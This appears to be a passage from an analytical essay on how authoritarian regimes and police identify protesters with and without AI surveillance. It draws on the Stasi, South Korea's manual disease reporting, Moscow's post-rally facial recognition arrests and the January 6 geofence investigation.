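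A regime can also fake continued monitoring during an outage. In January 2014, people near the clashes in central Kyiv received text messages saying that they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. Sending such a message requires a list of the phones near a cell tower, but no AI. The messages did not clear the streets, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled a month later, but those protesters were already in a large crowd. The same message might be much more convincing to someone at home who had only begun to suspect that the cameras were down.

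## What a regime can do without its AI, and after it returns

A police force that loses its AI still has officers, informers and guns, and once the software returns, the police can use it to search whatever the cameras recorded during the outage. If people fear the police and the later search enough to stay home, mass protest won't form, however long the outage lasts.

### What people and older tools can replace

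Police can control a place without AI. Under a curfew, they don't have to work out who is a protester, because anyone outdoors is breaking the rules. Bangladesh's army used a curfew to empty the streets within days in July 2024. Roadblocks also work. If an officer needs 30 seconds to compare an identity card with a printed list, about 2,800 officers could check a million commuters in three hours. A large capital may have that many officers available, but they would stop only people whose names were already on the list.

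Searching video without AI is much harder. In September 2017, Moscow connected more than 3,000 street cameras to face recognition, according to *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) by OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests. Three thousand cameras record 72,000 hours of video a day. Officers watching at four times normal speed would need 2,250 eight-hour shifts to watch it all, and they would recognize only faces they already knew.

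Without AI, police could watch only the cameras along a march's route, but they would have to recognize the faces themselves. OVD-Info found that before face recognition, the people Russian police detained days or weeks after a protest were usually public figures, journalists or prominent activists. It counted 219 such detentions across 39 regions in 2018, mostly one or two per event. An AI outage would therefore make unknown protesters much safer, but well-known organizers would still be in danger.

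Messages are also hard to monitor without AI. Keyword filters are older than modern AI and could still delete every post containing a banned name, but they would miss puns and pictures. Informers can report a plan that two people made in a kitchen, where no camera would see them, but each informer covers only a few acquaintances and has to be present when they talk.

### Korea's month of manual reporting

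South Korea ran its national system for monitoring infectious diseases mostly by hand after the Daejeon fire of September 26, 2025. The fire disabled the software that collects reports from doctors and laboratories and passes them to the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency.

Within hours, the agency told doctors to phone its hotline about the most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome. The agency could not take all the ordinary cases by phone and fax, so by the next day it had built an online form on a commercial service. Doctors phoned or faxed their local health center, where staff typed the essential facts into the form. Analysts then reviewed the entries, and regional offices checked some of them by phone. The original system came back on October 28, after 32 days, and the health centers had another three weeks to load the missing reports into it.

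The agency later compared the two sets of records for 21 diseases. The improvised forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 that the restored system eventually showed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same health centers supplied both counts, so a case that no doctor reported would be missing from both. The agency also did not measure how much slower its responses were or how many extra hours its staff worked.

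The workload was light by police standards. Those 3,913 cases come to about 120 a day, or roughly one every two days for each of the country's 261 or so health centers. They made up most of the reports, so including other diseases would less than double the load. A big city's metro carries millions of passengers a day, too many for any staff to record their faces by hand. The doctors were also trying to help, and the forms left out patients' names, which police need most.

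A regime could probably handle a short list of urgent cases by phone, as Korea did for its most dangerous diseases. Police might do this for a few hundred wanted organizers. But the form Korea used ran on the internet, so a government that shut down the network to slow protesters could also disable its own substitute.

### How many people surveillance needs without AI

East Germany watched its whole population largely by hand. According to the Stasi Records Archive, the secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in the late 1980s. The country had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so about one in 57 was a Stasi employee or informer. At the same rate, China would need 8 million full-time employees and more than 16 million informers. The comparison is rough, partly because the Stasi's staff also included foreign spies.

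The Stasi-Mediathek reports that Stasi officers in postal uniforms filtered all letters at East Germany's 15 sorting offices, and that from the 1970s they had machines to open envelopes. More than 2,900 people worked on cross-border phone calls and radio signals alone, according to Germany's federal archives, the Bundesarchiv. Officers used card indexes to find a person in this material, and the Stasi Records Archive holds cards from about 5,700 of these indexes.

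Olvera (2024) writes in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* that this human monitoring kept dissent from taking root for decades. This overstates its success in the early years, since Soviet tanks had to put down a nationwide uprising in June 1953, but it is more accurate for the years after that. In the 1980s the Stasi often avoided arresting opponents, which would have looked bad abroad, and secretly ruined their careers and reputations instead. An officer has to study someone for months to do that, so a regime could not improvise it during a two-day outage.

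One reason for a regime to buy AI is to employ fewer people. The economist Martin Beraja told Olvera that AI surveillance gives poor autocracies the deterrent power of a patrol without the expense of employing a patrol force. A regime that saved money this way would have fewer officers to send out when the software failed.

### When the staff or the skills have gone

Kim, Lee and colleagues call this kind of dependence "AI lock-in" in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that heavy reliance on AI makes people lose skills and leaves them less able to function when it becomes unavailable. They think this has already begun for individuals, societies and nations. But they argue from scenarios and do not measure how much skill anyone has lost.

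*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them. Later operators would never have done the work by hand. If she was right, a regime's ability to work without AI would seem intact for years after it adopted the technology, then weaken as officers who remembered the old methods retired.

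There is little measured evidence, and it comes from other kinds of work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues. In their model, people can lose knowledge that the AI lacks without noticing. For a police officer, that knowledge might include which café the organizers use.

A more direct measurement comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that people who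 scan images for a living could get worse at it within months of starting to use AI.

Skilled people may also lack the controls they need to take over from the AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that designers may leave out human controls altogether, as with a self-driving car that has no steering wheel. If a police platform had no screen for dispatching patrols manually, experienced dispatchers would have to start again with radios and paper maps.

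A regime can prevent much of the damage from an AI outage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures as ways to make an interruption less damaging. Police who practiced without their software one day a month would keep more of their skill, but the regime would have to keep paying people whom the software was supposed to replace.

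For now, lost skill probably matters little, because even China still does much of this work with people. The more officers a future regime replaces with AI, the more lost skill would matter.

### Would the people called back obey?

A government with too few police may turn to its army. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which the police could not contain a mostly peaceful mass movement demanding that a dictator step down. The table counts the armies' first responses and how often the leader lost power within a year.

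| Army's response | Crises | Leader gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 |
| Refused to, or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

Armies failed to defend the ruler in 21 of the 40 crises, and many rulers fell even when the army did shoot. But soldiers wouldn't necessarily disobey half the time during an AI outage, because Croissant and colleagues chose crises in which the police had already lost control. A crowd of 2,000 on the first night would give a general little reason to think the regime was finished. Generals may also abandon a ruler because he is about to fall, in which case their refusal is partly a result of the collapse.

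Replacing soldiers with software could make the remaining soldiers less loyal. Kingma Neu (2021) describes dictators who build up civilian support so that they no longer depend on the army and can give it less power. She argues that an army weakened in this way is more likely to attempt a coup during mass protests. Officers who had lost their influence to AI would have a similar motive. A ruler can reduce the danger by choosing commanders for personal loyalty, but they would still need trained people under them.

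Nobody seems to have studied how forces behave when a government recalls them after automating their work. Some might be glad of the pay, while others might resent having lost their jobs. Either way, recalling thousands of people would alert their families that something has gone wrong, so opponents could notice the outage sooner.

A regime with enough staff can't be sure they will obey, either. East Germany still had its huge secret police in October 1989, but the army stayed in its barracks during that year's protests.

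### How Moscow found protesters afterwards

On April 21, 2021, Muscovites rallied for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police made few arrests at the rally and used no violence. Afterward, officers began going to people's homes. They detained more than 100 people within a week and eventually at least 363, according to OVD-Info. That is about 6 percent of the crowd, which officials put at about 6,000. Official counts are often too low, so the true share was probably smaller.

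Some detentions came two days after a protest and others more than five months after. On November 25, 2021, police were still filing reports on the winter protests held about ten months earlier.

The software compares a face in the video with a stored photograph, such as one from a passport, and gives a similarity score. It matched one activist at 77.87 percent even though he wore a medical mask. An expert told OVD-Info that phone records could narrow such a search from the whole city to the tens of thousands of people who were nearby.

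The matches were not always good enough to use. OVD-Info heard from 164 people whom the authorities had told about photo or video evidence of them at the April rally. Police released 33 of them without filing a report, in some cases because officers could not match them to the images. But once a case reached court, the result was rarely overturned. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow cases and found that about 90 percent of 153 appeals failed.

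Police rarely mention face recognition in their paperwork. OVD-Info infers its use from the similarity scores in some files, from what officers told detainees, and from how many unknown people suddenly appeared among those arrested. A change of policy could explain part of the increase, since the police had evidently chosen to arrest people later. But they could hardly have done that without some way to find the people they had let go home.

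Moscow's police have continued to use the system. OVD-Info later counted at least 595 cases in which face recognition was used against dissenters in Russia, 141 of them detentions meant to prevent a protest. In October 2025, a rights group said police were using the system to detain men who had appealed their conscription orders, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025).

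### What four years of searching can do

US investigators of the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol went much further than the Moscow police. Their work is the best-documented example of what police can do with stored phone data and video. It is weak evidence of how a dictatorship would treat peaceful marchers, because the crime was a violent riot in a democracy and the defendants had lawyers and full trials.

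Agents wrote to Google the same day and asked it to keep a copy of its data, according to the U.S. government's *United States' Supplement to Its Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Suppress* (2023). A week later, a judge approved a warrant for accounts whose phones had reported a location inside the building. The warrant produced 5,723 accounts. Investigators removed accounts that also appeared there just before or after the riot, since their owners probably worked in the building. They also removed most of those whose location was too uncertain. On January 18, a judge ordered Google to identify the owners of the remaining 1,535 accounts.

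Deleting the data made things worse for some people. Seventy accounts were missing from the newest copy but still appeared in older ones. Investigators put 37 of them back on the list despite their uncertain locations, because they took the deletion as a sign of guilt. In May, a second warrant covering the Capitol grounds led to an order to identify 7,806 more accounts. Only about a third of Google users had switched on the feature that produced this data.

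Two years after the January 6 attack on the U.S. Capitol, police had arrested more than 950 people (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). After four years, prosecutors had charged about 1,583, and the FBI was still looking for others (U.S. Department of Justice, *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol*, 2025). emptywheel's *The MAGA Tourist Geofence and the Violent Confederate Flag-Toting Geofence* gives estimates of 2,000 to 3,200 people inside the building. The number charged is about half to four-fifths of those estimates, although some defendants never went in.

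This was a far larger share than in Moscow, and reaching it took one of the most resource-intensive investigations in the Justice Department's history. A dictatorship could skip most of the legal work. It could also do much of the search without AI, because an ordinary database query can find every phone that was near a square at 3 p.m. A company held the data, so a failure of the police's own systems would not have affected it.

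### Whether the evidence survives the outage

Much depends on what stops working, and for protesters a failure of the software alone is the worst case.

| What fails | What police can still use afterwards |
|---|---|
| Analysis | All the video, once the software returns |
| Analysis and recording | Phone records, private cameras, officers' own footage, videos that protesters posted |
| Analysis, recording and archives | Whatever copies other agencies and companies hold, and witnesses |

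An outage that stops only the analysis of footage may not help protesters even if it lasts until the footage is deleted, because one clerk could copy the files before then. Under Moscow's rules, the city keeps video from residential entrances and courtyards for 5 days and from crowded places for 30. If someone reserves a recording, the city keeps it for another 30 days. The software would therefore have to stay down for about a month before video of a march began to disappear. The reports from November 2021 suggest that police had kept what they needed from January.

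Stopping the recording as well protects people better, but not completely. Russian police have used videos from Telegram and YouTube in court, so people who film a protest to encourage others may also supply evidence against the protesters.

Destroyed archives are the hardest to replace. As East Germany's government collapsed, Stasi officers shredded files to hide what they had done. The Irish Times' *Secret society* reports that workers had reassembled the contents of only 250 of 16,000 sacks, and that the whole job would have taken an estimated 400 years without new scanning technology. A modern regime could recover more easily if it kept copies. Its passport photographs probably exist in several places, but a list of informers or suspects may exist in only one.

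### When later punishment keeps people at home

Even a regime that can identify everyone in a large crowd may be unable to try them all. Moscow's courts received more than 180 cases in the week after the April rally. At that pace, trying all 6,000 people officials counted at the rally would have taken about eight months, and trying 100,000 would take more than ten years. A regime could add judges or drop the hearings, but it would still need a cell for each prisoner.

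Light penalties don't have that limit. Once a regime had identified 100,000 marchers, software like Iran's headscarf system could fine all of them in a day. Large numbers therefore protect marchers better from prison than from losing money, a job or a passport. Organizers get the least protection, because a regime that can imprison only 500 people will choose the ones it thinks matter most.

The threat of later punishment should deter nearly everyone who thinks about it from joining a small protest. If 500 people protest and the regime survives, the police have months to find each of them and enough cells to hold them all.

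A change of government can cancel the punishment. East Germans occupied the first Stasi office on December 4, 1989, and stormed the headquarters on January 15, 1990. More than 2 million Germans have since read the Stasi's files on them. In the US, Donald Trump promised to pardon the January 6 rioters on the first day of a new term (ABC News, 2025). He pardoned nearly all of them on January 20, 2025, though many had already served their sentences.

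Replacing the leader may not be enough if the police and their archives survive. After the 2013 coup, Egyptians who had marched against Mubarak lived under much the same security forces as before.

People therefore fear being identified less if they think the protest could bring down the regime. In the invented example from the section on models, someone who gave the regime an even chance of surviving could count the later risk as 0.10 instead of 0.20. As a crowd grows and the regime looks weaker, that risk shrinks further and more people become willing to join. But if everyone expects the systems to be back by morning, few people will think the regime is about to fall, and the rest will count the later risk in full.
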